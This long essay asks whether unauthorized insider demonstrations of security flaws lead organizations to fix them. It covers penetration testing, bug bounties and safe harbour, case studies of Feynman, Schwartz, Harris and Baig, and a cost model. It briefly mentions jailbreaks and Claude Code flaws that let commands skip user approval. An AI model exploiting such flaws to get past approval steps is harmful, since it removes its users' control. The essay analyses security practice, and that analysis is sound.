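# Do informal insider demonstrations of security weakness change organizational behaviour?

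## What counts as a demonstration, and what counts as change

In an insider demonstration, an employee or contractor proves that an organization's security has a weakness by using the weakness, rather than only describing it. The demonstration need not involve a computer. According to Open Culture's *Learn How Richard Feynman Cracked the Safes with Atomic Secrets* (2013), the physicist opened a colleague's locked filing cabinet at the wartime atomic bomb laboratory in Los Alamos, took out a report and handed it back to show that the lock was useless. The cabinet's owner can respond to such a demonstration by buying a better lock, but she can also rightly complain that a colleague has been going through secret papers.

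An insider who demonstrates a security weakness usually hopes the organization will fix it. Professional penetration testers often share that hope. *Remediate Penetration Test Findings*, published by the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, lists a "dramatic" demonstration to convince decision-makers among the common purposes of a penetration test. Whether organizations change after such a demonstration is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as a demonstration and what counts as change.

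### Inside or outside, with or without permission

Two questions separate an informal insider demonstration from its neighbours: was the person inside the organization, and did they have permission?

"Inside" covers employees and contractors. *Security Experts Discuss CISA's Insider Threat Guide Updates* (Alger, 2026) quotes several security executives who also include vendors, business partners and even AI agents with access to company systems. The narrower sense is more useful for demonstrations, because an employer can dismiss an employee or end a contract but has no such power over a stranger.

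Permission has a fairly exact meaning in this field. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *Rules of Engagement (ROE)* as guidelines and constraints that are set before a test starts and give the testers authority for defined activities. Approval therefore has to come first and have limits. A manager who says "good catch" afterwards has forgiven the act without authorizing it.

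| | Permission in advance | No permission |
|---|---|---|
| Inside | Authorized test by the organization's own staff | Informal insider demonstration |
| Outside | Authorized test by a hired firm, or research under published bounty rules | Uninvited break-in, which may end in an outsider's report |

A warning differs from everything in the table because the person who gives it reports a weakness without using it. An employee who writes a memo about bad locks, for example, has given a warning. Warnings are easier to doubt than demonstrations. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* makes the same distinction within technical work. A scanning program checks only whether a vulnerability might exist, while a tester confirms the vulnerability by exploiting it. Scanners raise many false alarms, so a manager who receives a scanner's list has a decent reason to discount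 it. A successful break-in removes that reason, but NIST considers this kind of confirmation the riskiest part of an assessment, with the most potential to affect the system under test.

Companies that pay for vulnerability reports may pay more if the researcher also demonstrates the weakness. Under Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines*, a researcher who reports a vulnerability without a working exploit may receive only part of the reward, but may receive more if they supply the exploit within 90 days.

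### Penetration tests, red teams, bounties and safe harbour

A penetration test is an authorized test of a particular system that ends in a list of findings. NIST describes four phases. During planning, the parties agree on rules and goals and management documents its approval, but no testing happens yet. During discovery, the testers gather information and compare what they find with databases of known flaws. In the attack phase, they try to exploit the suspected flaws. When they succeed, they often gain new access and return to discovery. Reporting runs alongside the other three phases. At the end, the testers normally hand over a document that describes the vulnerabilities, rates the risk and advises on repairs.

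Such a test can start on the internal network, where the testers have an ordinary employee's access and try to gain more. Technically, they can do exactly what an informal insider demonstrator does. The difference is that the test has been approved and someone has already agreed to read the report.

A red team plays the attacker against an organization, again with permission. In the official US definition, NIST's *red team*, the aim is to improve security by demonstrating the impact of successful attacks and showing what works for the defenders. A red team therefore tests not only machines but also whether people notice an attack and what they do about it. AI developers also use the term for people who try to make a model misbehave.

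A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report security flaws under published rules. Microsoft excludes its current employees, anyone who left within the past six months, and contractors who have had access to its corporate network in that time. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, published bounty rules in May 2026 that exclude "compromises involving an insider" and physical intrusions. Some AI developers define flaws more broadly than other organizations do. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* accepts reports of AI agents taking harmful actions, but not of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules.

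Employees generally have a different route from third parties. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists a disclosure policy and bounties for third parties and, separately, a whistleblowing and anti-retaliation policy under which employees can report concerns. The employee policy is a channel for warnings, so an employee who wants to prove a weakness exists by exploiting it would still need permission.

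Safe harbour is a promise not to punish or sue someone who tests security in good faith within stated rules. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and four partner agencies offer sample wording in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026). A company that adopts it agrees to treat research that follows its policy as authorized, not to pursue or recommend legal action, and to make the authorization known if a third party brings a case against the researcher.

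The promise is narrow and fits insiders badly. CISA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template*, a model for US government agencies, addresses it to "anyone in the general public". Researchers may use an exploit only as far as they need to confirm the flaw, and must stop as soon as they meet sensitive data. The template also rules out physical testing, such as tests of office access or open doors. A person who enters a colleague's office, opens the cabinet and takes a secret report has broken most of these rules. The promise also covers only legal action, so an employer could keep it and still fire the person.

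US criminal law leaves a similar gap. In May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking statute. Research qualifies if the person accesses a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, takes care to avoid harm, and uses the results primarily to promote security. The policy also tells prosecutors to focus on people who are allowed into one part of a computer and knowingly enter another, such as other users' email. An insider demonstrator is in nearly the same position and would have to rely on the good-faith test. TechInformed's *Cyber agencies push disclosure beyond the reporting inbox* notes that the policy is internal guidance and gives defendants no enforceable right.

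### Five responses

An organization that has just watched someone get past its security can respond in several ways. In rough order of how far they change its security, they are:

1. Ignore it. The owner puts the report back and locks the cabinet with the same lock.
2. Punish the person. The laboratory suspends the colleague who opened the cabinet and leaves the lock alone. Punishing someone for having reported or shown a problem is retaliation.
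3. Make a narrow fix, which repairs only the weakness that the person showed. The owner gets a new lock for that one cabinet.
4. Make a broad fix, which removes the whole class of weakness or the practice that produced it. The laboratory replaces every lock of that model, or stops keeping secret papers in offices.
5. Change how it runs security, in a way that lasts. The laboratory pays someone to try the locks every year and report to the director, and the checks continue after everyone who remembers the first cabinet has left.

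Software has close equivalents. CISA and its partners ask developers to repair the reported flaw and then look for others of the same class, which is a narrow fix followed by a broad one. They also want senior leaders to be formally notified of recurring classes of flaw, with figures that support a plan to eliminate them. It would be lasting change if leaders acted on those figures year after year. Anthropic's bounty rules describe an attempt at a broad fix. Some flaws let Claude Code, the company's programming tool, run commands without the user approval it is supposed to get. The company had a project under way that it expected to provide "a more holistic fix" for all of them.

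Whether a fix is narrow or broad depends on how one defines the problem. New locks throughout the building are a broad fix for bad locks, but a rather narrow one for the habit of leaving bomb designs in filing cabinets. Some responses also fall between categories. For example, Anthropic may pay $100 for a report that leads it to describe a security risk in its documentation. Users can then guard against the risk, but the product behaves as before.

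Punishment fits awkwardly into the order because it happens to the person, while the other responses concern the weakness. Several responses can occur together. A laboratory can dismiss the safecracker and put new locks on every cabinet in the same week, which would look like a failure if we counted only dismissals and a success if we counted only locks. Every case therefore needs separate answers on whether the weakness was fixed and whether the person was punished, because knowing one tells us little about the other.

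Judging whether a weakness was fixed also takes care. Microsoft warns researchers that it may pay them before it releases a fix, so a payment does not prove a repair. The Center for Internet Security recommends that whoever makes a repair report back so that an internal team can check it. The most convincing check is a retest, in which a tester tries to exploit the same weakness again.

### Three obstacles to an answer

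Quiet fixes leave no public record. In software, a "silent fix" is one that a company leaves out of its release notes, a practice that CISA and its partners advise against. Outsiders can still take apart the new version and compare it with the old one, but they have nothing to inspect when an organization changes a door lock or closes an old administrator account. Formal tests can be hidden too. The Center for Internet Security notes that organizations increasingly commission penetration tests through outside lawyers to protect the reports from disclosure. The lack of a recorded fix is therefore weak evidence that nobody fixed anything. Neglect can also go unrecorded, so it would be a mistake to assume that most hidden cases ended in a fix.

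People also remember dramatic cases and forget dull ones. Open Culture calls the Feynman story "part of physics lore", and almost eighty years later Templeton (2023), in *Richard P. Feynman*, an article in the Los Alamos laboratory's magazine, still introduced him as the laboratory's "premier safecracker". A story is likely to survive if it has a famous hero or a good joke, or if it ends in a dismissal and a court case. If a clerk shows her manager that an old shared password still works, and the manager changes it that afternoon, nobody writes a book about it. There may be thousands of such clerks, or very few, so a collection of famous stories can show that a response is possible but not how common it is.

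The hardest obstacle, I would argue on the evidence of the bounty rules themselves, is that the organization may have planned the fix already.

An observer who saw a flaw reported in May and repaired in July would naturally credit the report, but the organization may already have known about the flaw. Microsoft's rules provide for flaws that its staff know about but have not yet fixed. Anthropic tells researchers that it will probably close new reports about Claude Code's approval step as duplicates if its existing project will fix the flaws they describe.

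The effect of a demonstration is the difference between what organizations did and what they would have done anyway. Suppose they fix 60 of 100 demonstrated weaknesses within a year, and 45 of 100 similar weaknesses that nobody demonstrated. The demonstrations then account for only 15 of the 60 repairs. A demonstration may also bring forward a repair that was due the following year. That is a real benefit if an attacker would have exploited the weakness in the meantime, but a count taken two years later would not show it.

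### Which evidence helps with which obstacle

Case reports match the question most closely because they describe actual insiders and what happened to them. A detailed report can show whether a repair was under way before the demonstration, which helps avoid crediting the demonstration with a fix that was already planned. Case reports are still subject to selective memory, since people record the cases they find memorable. Theories of organizational behaviour do not remove any of the obstacles by themselves, but they suggest when to expect repair, neglect or punishment, and therefore what to look for in the cases.

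Experiments are the best way to account for fixes that were already planned. If researchers randomly assign people to see a demonstration, get only a warning, or get nothing, any existing plans should be spread evenly between the groups. Experiments are usually less realistic, though, because changing one's own password in a study is a much smaller step than changing how a company guards its secrets. Surveys help with selective memory and, to some extent, with quiet fixes, because researchers can ask ordinary employees about events that never became public. They depend on those employees answering honestly.

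Audit and penetration-test records help researchers account for both quiet fixes and selective memory. Testers record dull findings as well as alarming ones, and researchers can use later entries to calculate a resolution rate, the share of reported findings that the organization later records as fixed. But an organization that has paid for authorized tests has already shown some willingness to hear about its weaknesses, so a high rate would not show how it treats an employee who gives an uninvited demonstration.

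Bug bounties and outsiders' break-ins leave dated reports and sometimes public replies, which make quiet fixes easier to trace. They reveal little about punishment at work, because the company does not employ the person who found the weakness. Staff warnings and dismissals at AI developers give direct evidence of how employers treat staff who raise concerns, but because they involve no demonstration, they cannot show what one would have added.

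## Four employees who showed or reported a weakness: Los Alamos, Intel, Microsoft and WhatsApp

Richard Feynman at Los Alamos and Randal Schwartz at Intel both got past their organization's security without permission, so their cases are insider demonstrations in the full sense. Andrew Harris at Microsoft and Attaullah Baig at WhatsApp gave warnings, and Baig says an authorized test had exposed the problem he reported. The sources range from a comic memoir to a criminal appeal and differ considerably in reliability.

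### Richard Feynman at Los Alamos and Oak Ridge

In *Los Alamos From Below*, a 1975 talk, Feynman recalled that the wartime laboratory at first kept its bomb papers in wooden filing cabinets with ordinary padlocks. A thief could tilt a cabinet backwards and pull the papers out through a gap under the bottom drawer without picking the padlock. Feynman picked the locks, told people how easy it was, and asked at general meetings for better ones.

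At one meeting the physicist Edward Teller said that he kept his most important secrets in his desk drawer. Feynman left the meeting quietly, found he could reach the papers from underneath at the back, and emptied the drawer. He then caught up with Teller and asked to see the desk. Teller realized what had happened almost as soon as he turned the key.

Feynman had no permission for any of this, and by his account he wasn't punished for it. The laboratory later got filing cabinets with combination locks. That was a broad fix, but it is harder to say whether he caused it. He says the new cabinets came after his lock-picking, but not who ordered them or why. Los Alamos was still half built when he arrived, with no fence yet around the technical area, so the laboratory may have been planning to get better cabinets anyway.

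The new locks were weaker than they looked. A combination had three numbers, each from a dial of 100, giving 1,000,000 possibilities. Feynman found that the lock would still open if each number was within two of the correct one. One trial number therefore covered five positions, so he needed only 100 ÷ 5 = 20 trial numbers for each wheel, or 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 combinations. He could try them all in eight hours once he had worked out how to change one number without disturbing the others.

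He also found a much quicker method that worked if a drawer was open. He could turn the dial, watch the bolt and work out the last two numbers. That left only 20 possibilities for the first number, so he could open the cabinet in about three minutes once it was locked. He practised until he could get the two numbers while leaning on a colleague's cabinet and chatting, and he kept a list in his office of everyone's last two numbers.

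Feynman hid his method for a long time. When colleagues needed a document from an absent person's safe, he would say that he had to fetch his tools, look up the numbers and shut the door. He opened the safe at once, then sat in the room for about 20 minutes so that the job would seem difficult. His colleagues learned that he could open safes, but not that an open drawer revealed most of the combination, which was the weakness they could have done something about.

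Feynman explained the weakness to a colonel at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee plant that separated uranium for the bomb. He tells the story in "Safecracker Meets Safecracker", a chapter of his memoir *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!* (1985). The colonel had an impressive safe, but behind its thick door was the same kind of lock as on the Los Alamos filing cabinets. While the colonel was reading a report with the safe open, Feynman worked out the last two numbers of the combination. He then told the colonel that the safe was not secure, and when the colonel challenged him to prove it, he opened it in front of him. Afterwards he explained his method and advised the colonel to have everyone keep their safes and cabinets locked while they worked.

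The colonel sent staff a note asking whether Feynman had been in or near their offices, and told everyone who answered yes to change their combination. On Feynman's next visit the staff begged him not to come near them, but they went on working with their cabinets open.

Changing the combinations made the numbers Feynman had stolen useless, but anyone else who leaned on an open cabinet could collect the new ones just as easily. The colonel had acted as if the danger were Feynman himself, and his remedy inconvenienced the staff, who blamed Feynman.

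Feynman was received very differently at Oak Ridge, where he went to discuss safety. The physicist Emilio Segrè had visited the plant and seen workers wheeling a large container of uranium solution. The Army knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb needed and believed the plant would never hold that much. It did not know that water slows neutrons and makes them far more effective, so that a much smaller amount in solution could start a deadly reaction. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, had two groups calculate safe limits and sent Feynman to deliver the results.

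Feynman toured the plant and found more hazards, including boxes of uranium stacked on both sides of the same wall. A colonel wanted him to give the engineers safety rules without explaining the physics, which was secret. Feynman replied, as Oppenheimer had told him to if he met resistance, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless its conditions were met. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. The company then set up groups to make their own calculations, and its engineers began to redesign the plant. Feynman returned a few months later to check the new design, which called for at least two valves everywhere so that one stuck valve could not cause an accident.

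Oppenheimer's backing surely helped, but two other factors may also explain the difference. The safety problem could have killed the people asked to fix it, while an open filing cabinet put nobody in the room in physical danger. Feynman had also brought calculations and a list of repairs for the safety problem. This comparison cannot show how much each factor mattered.

Feynman told two more stories about problems that new equipment did not fix. After the war he got to know the laboratory's locksmith, who had opened a captain's huge safe, apparently by great skill. The locksmith confessed that he had just tried the manufacturer's two factory combinations, and one had worked. Feynman then tried the same two combinations on safes around his building and, according to the chapter, opened about one in five.

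The other story concerns Frederic de Hoffmann, who was deciding which documents to declassify and whose nine cabinets held copies of everything in the Los Alamos library. While waiting in his office, Feynman started guessing the combination to one of them. He picked the lock on a desk drawer, found a sheet where a secretary had written the value of pi, and tried pi in various orders for 20 minutes. He then tried another mathematical constant, *e*, and 27-18-28 opened the cabinet. The other eight had the same combination. The laboratory had spent money on better locks, but the people who used them had undone much of the benefit.

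At least one demonstration nearly got Feynman arrested. Workmen had cut a hole in the fence to avoid walking to the gate. Feynman repeatedly went out through the gate and came back through the hole, until the sergeant on duty noticed that he kept leaving without ever coming in. The sergeant called a lieutenant and tried to have him jailed, and Feynman explained about the hole. He later won a bet by describing the hole in a letter that got past the laboratory's censors. He never mentions whether anyone repaired the hole.

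All of this comes from Feynman, a gifted storyteller, thirty to forty years after the events, and most of the stories end with him outwitting somebody. There is some support in a letter of April 1945, quoted by Templeton, who manages collections at the laboratory's research archive. In it, Feynman told his wife that he probably liked locks because he liked puzzles. The letter confirms that he was opening locks during the war and suggests that improving security was not his main reason. However, Templeton's article takes some of its other material from the memoir, and it does not mention the colonel's note or the reason for the new cabinets. Feynman's ability to open safes is therefore well supported, but the evidence for how other people responded is almost entirely his own account.

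### Randal Schwartz at Intel

Schwartz was a programmer who had written well-known books on the Perl programming language. He had worked for Intel as an independent contractor since the late 1980s. The fullest account of what he did there is the Oregon Court of Appeals' judgment on his appeal, *State v. Schwartz*, written by Chief Judge Deits (2001).

Schwartz worked for a time in Intel's Supercomputer Systems Division, whose machines could cost millions of dollars and had uses such as nuclear weapons safety. In the spring of 1992 he quarrelled with an administrator over a fault in the e-mail system and decided to leave the division. Intel closed his accounts on its computers but missed one, on a machine called Brillig. He went on working for a different part of the company.

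In March 1993 another administrator noticed that Schwartz was running a program that let him reach an Intel computer from outside the company. He wanted to use his e-mail while travelling. He admitted that such access broke company policy and agreed to change the program. In July the administrator found him running a similar one, and Schwartz argued that he had made it secure. After the administrator objected again, Schwartz moved the program to another machine and finally to Brillig, where he was not supposed to have an account.

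That autumn Schwartz downloaded Crack, a program that guesses passwords, and ran it on password files from several Intel computers. On Brillig it found the password of a user whom Deits calls "Ron B.", and Schwartz logged in with it, knowing he had no authority to do so. He copied the division's whole password file to another machine, and Crack then found the passwords of more than 35 people, including the division's general manager.

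Schwartz gave his version in a statement for his legal fund, which Uphoff (1995) forwarded to a computer-security mailing list in *Perl guru Randal Schwartz convicted*. According to the statement, the first password was the dictionary word "deacon", and a vice president was using "pre$ident". According to a 1995 news summary, 48 of 600 passwords, or 8 percent, were cracked.

Accounts of Schwartz's motives differ. Deits wrote that Schwartz apparently hoped to win back the respect he had lost, by showing that the division's security had declined since he left. Schwartz wrote that he feared the division had stopped checking for weak passwords and that he wanted to give Intel good value. He may have had both motives. A university lecturer, in the course notes *Hacking and Computer Crime*, thought it very likely that Schwartz had always meant to improve Intel's security.

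Schwartz realized he had overstepped but told no one, which made his good intentions harder to believe. He stored the results and went to California to teach a class. When he came back, he ran Crack on the same file again, on a faster computer, because he wanted "the most interesting figures" for his report. On October 28, 1993, an administrator noticed the program running. Intel staff decided the next day to contact the police, who searched Schwartz's home on November 1.

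Intel therefore never received the report, so we cannot learn from this case how it would have treated a contractor who reported a list of bad passwords on the first morning. Intel saw a man who had twice broken its rules on outside access and was using an account it thought it had closed. He had a stolen password file and a program still working through it. Schwartz himself wrote that a co-worker had feared he was a spy, and that Intel would probably have been right to end his contract.

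In July 1995 a jury convicted him of three counts of computer crime under Oregon law. The first concerned the programs for outside access, not password cracking. The other two were for using a computer with the purpose of theft, one for the password file and one for the individual passwords.

Uphoff (1995) forwarded Schwartz's own account of the sentence to the same list, under the title *my sentence*. The judge reduced the first count to a misdemeanour and imposed five years of probation, with 90 days in jail that would begin no earlier than September 1998 and that the court could cancel for good behaviour. The theft counts brought two years of probation and 480 hours of community service. Schwartz also had to tell any future employer or client about the conviction before they hired him. Intel was asking for about $72,000 in restitution, and he had by then spent more than $100,000 on his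 defence.

His appeal raised the question of whether copying secret material counts as theft, which matters to anyone who copies it to prove that it is badly protected. Schwartz argued that he could not have stolen the passwords, because Intel still had them and could still use them. The prosecution replied that a password is valuable only while nobody else knows it. Deits noted that the Oregon statute expressly covers theft of "proprietary information", which several people can possess at once, and concluded that copying could count as taking. Schwartz was convicted even though Intel had conceded, according to the same 1995 news summary, that there was no evidence he had taken the passwords out of its systems.

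Schwartz ran Crack a second time because he wanted more impressive figures, and this led to a separate theft conviction. He asked the court to treat the two theft counts as one, but Deits refused because several weeks had passed between the runs and Schwartz had had time to give up his plan.

The court upheld all three convictions in 2001. It reversed only the restitution order, because the trial judge had refused to hear evidence on whether Intel had needed $8,779.45 of outside legal advice. Public.Law's *ORS 164.377*, an annotated copy of the statute, records that the Oregon Supreme Court then declined to review the case. Schwartz had the convictions expunged in 2007, more than a decade after the trial.

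Almost nothing is known about what Intel changed. The appeal judgment doesn't describe new password rules or how the company closed old accounts afterwards, but the court had no legal reason to include either. Schwartz complained that the damages Intel claimed came from "mopping up" after things he might have done, so the company evidently did some cleaning up. It presumably took the cracked passwords out of use, but that would be a narrow fix and wouldn't show whether the division began checking for weak passwords again.

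Accounts also differ on Schwartz's position. When the expungement made the news, a mailing-list writer who signs as security curmudgeon (2007) complained in *the ever changing story of Randall Schwartz* that recent articles made it sound as if Schwartz had left Intel before he cracked the passwords. The writer recalled that people were outraged at the time because security administrators routinely cracked passwords. Deits also describes Schwartz as still an Intel contractor, but says he no longer worked for the division whose passwords he cracked. Checking passwords is routine for the administrator responsible for them, but Schwartz had given up that job more than a year earlier.

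Because a jury had found Schwartz guilty, Deits had to state the facts in the light most favourable to the prosecution, while Schwartz was raising money for his defence. Their accounts still agree that Schwartz used a cracked password, copied the file and reported nothing before a colleague caught him, so the evidence here is much stronger than for the Los Alamos stories.

### Andrew Harris at Microsoft

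Harris warned Microsoft about a security weakness, and by his account the company declined to act on the warning for years. The main source is *Microsoft Chose Profit Over Security and Left U.S. Government Vulnerable to Russian Hack, Whistleblower Says*, a June 2024 investigation by ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom.

Harris worked on a Microsoft team that responded to attacks on important customers. In 2016, he was trying to explain how hackers had got into one company's cloud accounts and left hardly any trace. He came to suspect a Microsoft product that lets employees sign in once to use both their office network and cloud services such as e-mail. A server on the customer's premises checks an employee's identity and issues a digitally signed statement confirming it. The cloud service checks the signature and lets the employee in. An attacker who takes over the server can copy the secret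 key that makes the signatures and forge a statement for anyone in the organization. The cloud service cannot distinguish the forged statement from a real one.

Investigating such attacks was Harris's job, so he needed no special permission to study this weakness. He reported it to the Microsoft centre that handles security flaws. According to ProPublica, the centre answered that an attacker would first have to control the customer's server, so the weakness did not cross a "security boundary" and did not need an immediate fix.

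That reply is defensible, since customers can reasonably be expected to protect their own servers. Harris argued that a break-in at one local server should not also give an intruder undetected access to all of an organization's cloud e-mail. He proposed that Microsoft tell customers to switch off the single sign-in feature until it had a better solution. By his account, product managers objected that a public warning would alert hackers and could endanger government contracts for cloud services. He privately warned some customers, including the New York Police Department, which switched the feature off.

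In November 2017 the security company CyberArk published the technique under the name Golden SAML, along with a tool that carried it out. The dispute at Microsoft was about who was responsible for the problem, and Harris still could not get the change he wanted, even though a working demonstration was now available to anyone. This counts against the explanation that Microsoft held back only because nobody had proved the attack could work.

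Harris left in August 2020 for CrowdStrike, a security company that competes with Microsoft. A few months later, the SolarWinds attack became public. Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds software, which many US agencies used. Once inside some of the victims' networks, they forged sign-in statements to reach e-mail and other files in the cloud. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress in 2021 that the hackers had not exploited a vulnerability in any Microsoft product or service. That statement holds only if the weakness Harris had reported does not count as a vulnerability, which was the company's earlier view. ProPublica reports that Microsoft took steps to reduce the risk after the attack.

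Microsoft did not dispute ProPublica's findings. It replied that protecting customers is its highest priority, that its response team reviews every report carefully, and that its assessment of this issue had gone through several reviews and matched the industry consensus. The account depends heavily on Harris, who has an interest in having been right, but ProPublica also interviewed former colleagues and found social media posts that supported him. His claims about what managers told him in private are the hardest to check.

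Harris does not appear to have suffered retaliation in the sense used here. Microsoft did not dismiss him, and he quit after years of frustration. The company left the weakness in place but did little to Harris for reporting it, so a search for punished employees would have missed the case.

### Attaullah Baig at WhatsApp

Baig joined WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, in September 2021 and sued Meta and several executives four years later. According to CyberScoop's *Former WhatsApp security manager sues company for privacy violations, professional retaliation* (2025), his complaint describes a "Red Team Exercise" he carried out with Meta's central security team soon after joining. The exercise allegedly showed that about 1,500 WhatsApp engineers had unrestricted access to user data and could move or steal it without leaving a record.

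If the complaint is accurate, an authorized internal test exposed the problem, and the central team knew the result as well as Baig did.

The complaint says he then tried to alert executives five times over the following year. His argument was legal as well as technical, because Meta was bound by a 2020 privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator. In August and September 2022 he told a group of executives that WhatsApp had only ten engineers working on security, while companies of similar size usually had teams of around 200. He also alleged that WhatsApp had no inventory of the user data it collected, could not confirm where all of it was stored, and was losing about 100,000 accounts a day to hijackers.

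Baig says his supervisor ignored these concerns and told him to work on less critical tasks. In his account of the retaliation, the same supervisor had praised his focus three months before he first raised the concerns, and he received his first negative feedback three days after he raised them. He also says that executives later requested a security report from him, that a manager called it the worst document he had ever seen, and that his performance ratings fell. In January 2024 Baig wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and accused the central security team of falsifying reports. In November he complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what listed companies tell investors, and to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the labour agency that handles many retaliation complaints.

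Reports give different dates for his dismissal. Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* (2025) puts it in February 2025, less than two months after he told Zuckerberg about the SEC complaint. CyberScoop gives April 11, but also reports that Meta told him in February he would be included in its upcoming performance-based layoffs. The dates are consistent if he got notice in February and left in April.

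Meta denies that it retaliated. WhatsApp's vice president of policy, Carl Woog, said that Baig had lost his job for poor performance and was now making "distorted claims". Another spokesman disputed Baig's description of himself as head of security, saying that his formal title was software engineering manager and that other security staff were more senior.

The company also told CyberScoop that OSHA had cleared WhatsApp of wrongdoing, and shared two letters about Baig's complaint to the agency, which OSHA had dismissed. OSHA found that Baig had not made even an initial case and saw no likely link between his reports and his treatment, largely because documents he had supplied himself showed repeated concerns about his performance or behaviour. But Baig alleges that the bad reviews were themselves the retaliation, and the reviews alone cannot settle why managers wrote them. OSHA also did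 not say whether 1,500 engineers really had unrestricted access to user data.

The courts have not decided that either. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed the suit in March 2026. Baig had sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees of listed companies who report certain kinds of fraud and securities violations, so an accurate report of a security weakness may not be covered. Beeler found that he had not adequately alleged that he reported a breach of SEC rules or the elements of fraud, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader’s Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026). His reports about cybersecurity did not concern internal accounting controls, according to a summary in Law360's *Baig v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al*.

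The judge allowed Baig to amend his complaint, and he did. Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good* reports that Meta has since asked the court to permanently dismiss the fourth version. Meta argues that this version repeats theories the judge has already rejected and still fails to show that the managers accused of retaliation knew about his protected reports.

It is not publicly known whether WhatsApp has since restricted its engineers' access. Baig alleges that in early 2024 he was still documenting cases in which tens of thousands of Meta employees could easily access user data. In its public reply, Meta defends its general record on privacy but does not address the figure of 1,500. The company denies Baig's detailed allegation, and no court has yet tested its facts.

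### What four chosen cases can establish

| | What the person did | Permission | What happened to the weakness | What happened to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feynman | Opened cabinets and safes | None | New cabinets at Los Alamos; new combinations at Oak Ridge, but drawers stayed open | No formal punishment; staff avoided him |
| Schwartz | Cracked passwords, but did not report them | None | Some cleaning up; no known broad fix | Conviction, later expunged |
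| Harris | Gave repeated warnings | Part of his job | No general fix before the SolarWinds attack, by his account | Left by choice |
| Baig | Gave warnings after a red-team exercise | Authorized, by his account | Ignored, by his account | Dismissed; Meta cites performance |

These cases show that demonstrations do not always lead to punishment, and that even convincing ones do not always lead to the right repair. Feynman went on opening safes for years, and his colleagues brought him more to open. The colonel watched his own safe being opened and heard exactly why it was possible, but chose a remedy that did not fix the cause. Harris's case shows that an organization can fully understand a technical report and still decline to act because it does not accept that the problem is its own.

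These four cases cannot show whether a demonstration works better than a warning. Feynman demonstrated a weakness and Harris warned of one, but they also differed in their employer, their century and the cost of the repair they wanted. The new filing cabinet Feynman wanted was much cheaper than telling every customer to switch off a popular feature, as Harris wanted.

We also cannot tell from these four cases how often each response occurs, because the outcome affected which cases we know about. If Intel had thanked Schwartz, Deits would have had no appeal to decide. ProPublica would have had little reason to write about Harris if Microsoft had made the change he wanted in 2017, and Baig would have had no retaliation suit to file if Meta had promoted him. Feynman is the only one of the four whose demonstrations ended more or less harmlessly, and people remember them largely because he later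 became famous for physics.

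## Why an organization might fix, ignore or punish

A sensible manager can leave a weakness in place because the repair would cost more than she expects to lose, so the Oak Ridge colonel's response to Feynman need not have come from vanity or stupidity.

### A small model of the decision

Suppose a manager has learned of a weakness and must decide whether to pay for a repair. In a simple model, she fixes it when

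s × p × L > c

Here L is the loss if someone exploits the weakness, p is her estimate of the chance that someone does, s is the share of the loss that falls on her unit, and c is the cost of the fix. The left side is the loss her unit should expect if she does nothing.

Suppose a manager could fix a weakness for $200,000. If someone exploited it, the organization would lose $10 million, and half of that loss would fall on her unit. She puts the chance of this at 2%, so her unit's expected loss is 0.5 × 0.02 × $10 million = $100,000. The fix would cost more than that, so she does nothing. Then an employee demonstrates the weakness, and she raises her estimate to 8%. Her unit's expected loss is now $400,000, so the fix is worth its cost.

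If only a fifth of the loss falls on her unit, she leaves the weakness in place, even though the demonstration convinces her just as thoroughly. Her unit's expected loss at 8% is 0.2 × 0.08 × $10 million = $160,000, which is still less than the cost of the fix. Her decision is good for her unit but bad for the organization, whose expected loss is $800,000.

Rearranging the inequality gives the lowest chance at which she will act, p = c ÷ (s × L). This threshold is 4% when her unit bears half the loss and 10% when it bears a fifth. A demonstration changes her decision only if it moves her estimate across the threshold.

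p is the chance that somebody tries multiplied by the chance that they succeed. She might have put the chance of an attempt at 10% and the chance of success at 20%, which gives 2%. A demonstration shows her that getting in is easy, so she raises the chance of success to 80%, and p rises to 8%. But she has learned little about how likely anyone is to try. Even if she became certain that every attempt would succeed, p would rise only to 10%, and at s = 0.2 the fix would just break even.

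This is a cruder relative of the Gordon–Loeb model, a standard tool in the economics of security, which *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) explains for a practical audience. In that model a breach has probability v and would cost L, so the expected loss is vL. Spending an amount z lowers the probability to S(z, v), and the firm chooses z to maximize

[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

The organization stops spending when another dollar would reduce its expected loss by only a dollar. For two broad classes of S, the best amount to spend is never more than 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37%, though other researchers have found exceptions. The limit doesn't hold in the manager's model either, because a single repair removes the whole risk at a fixed price.

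If she can also buy a partial repair, the model gives one reason why narrow fixes are attractive. Suppose new combinations cost $10,000 and she believes they will cut the risk from 8% to 3%. With s = 0.5, she expects them to save her unit $250,000. The broad fix would then remove only the remaining 3%, worth $150,000, which is less than it would cost. Stopping there makes sense if she is right about the new combinations, but if a thief can collect the new numbers as easily as the old ones, the risk has not fallen and she still needs the broad fix.

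Few managers make this calculation, and nobody can measure p very precisely. The cost of a fix can also include much more than new locks. According to Harris, Microsoft's product managers worried about losing government contracts. The model is more useful for predicting which way a decision will move than for predicting the decision itself.

### When the demonstrator looks like the danger

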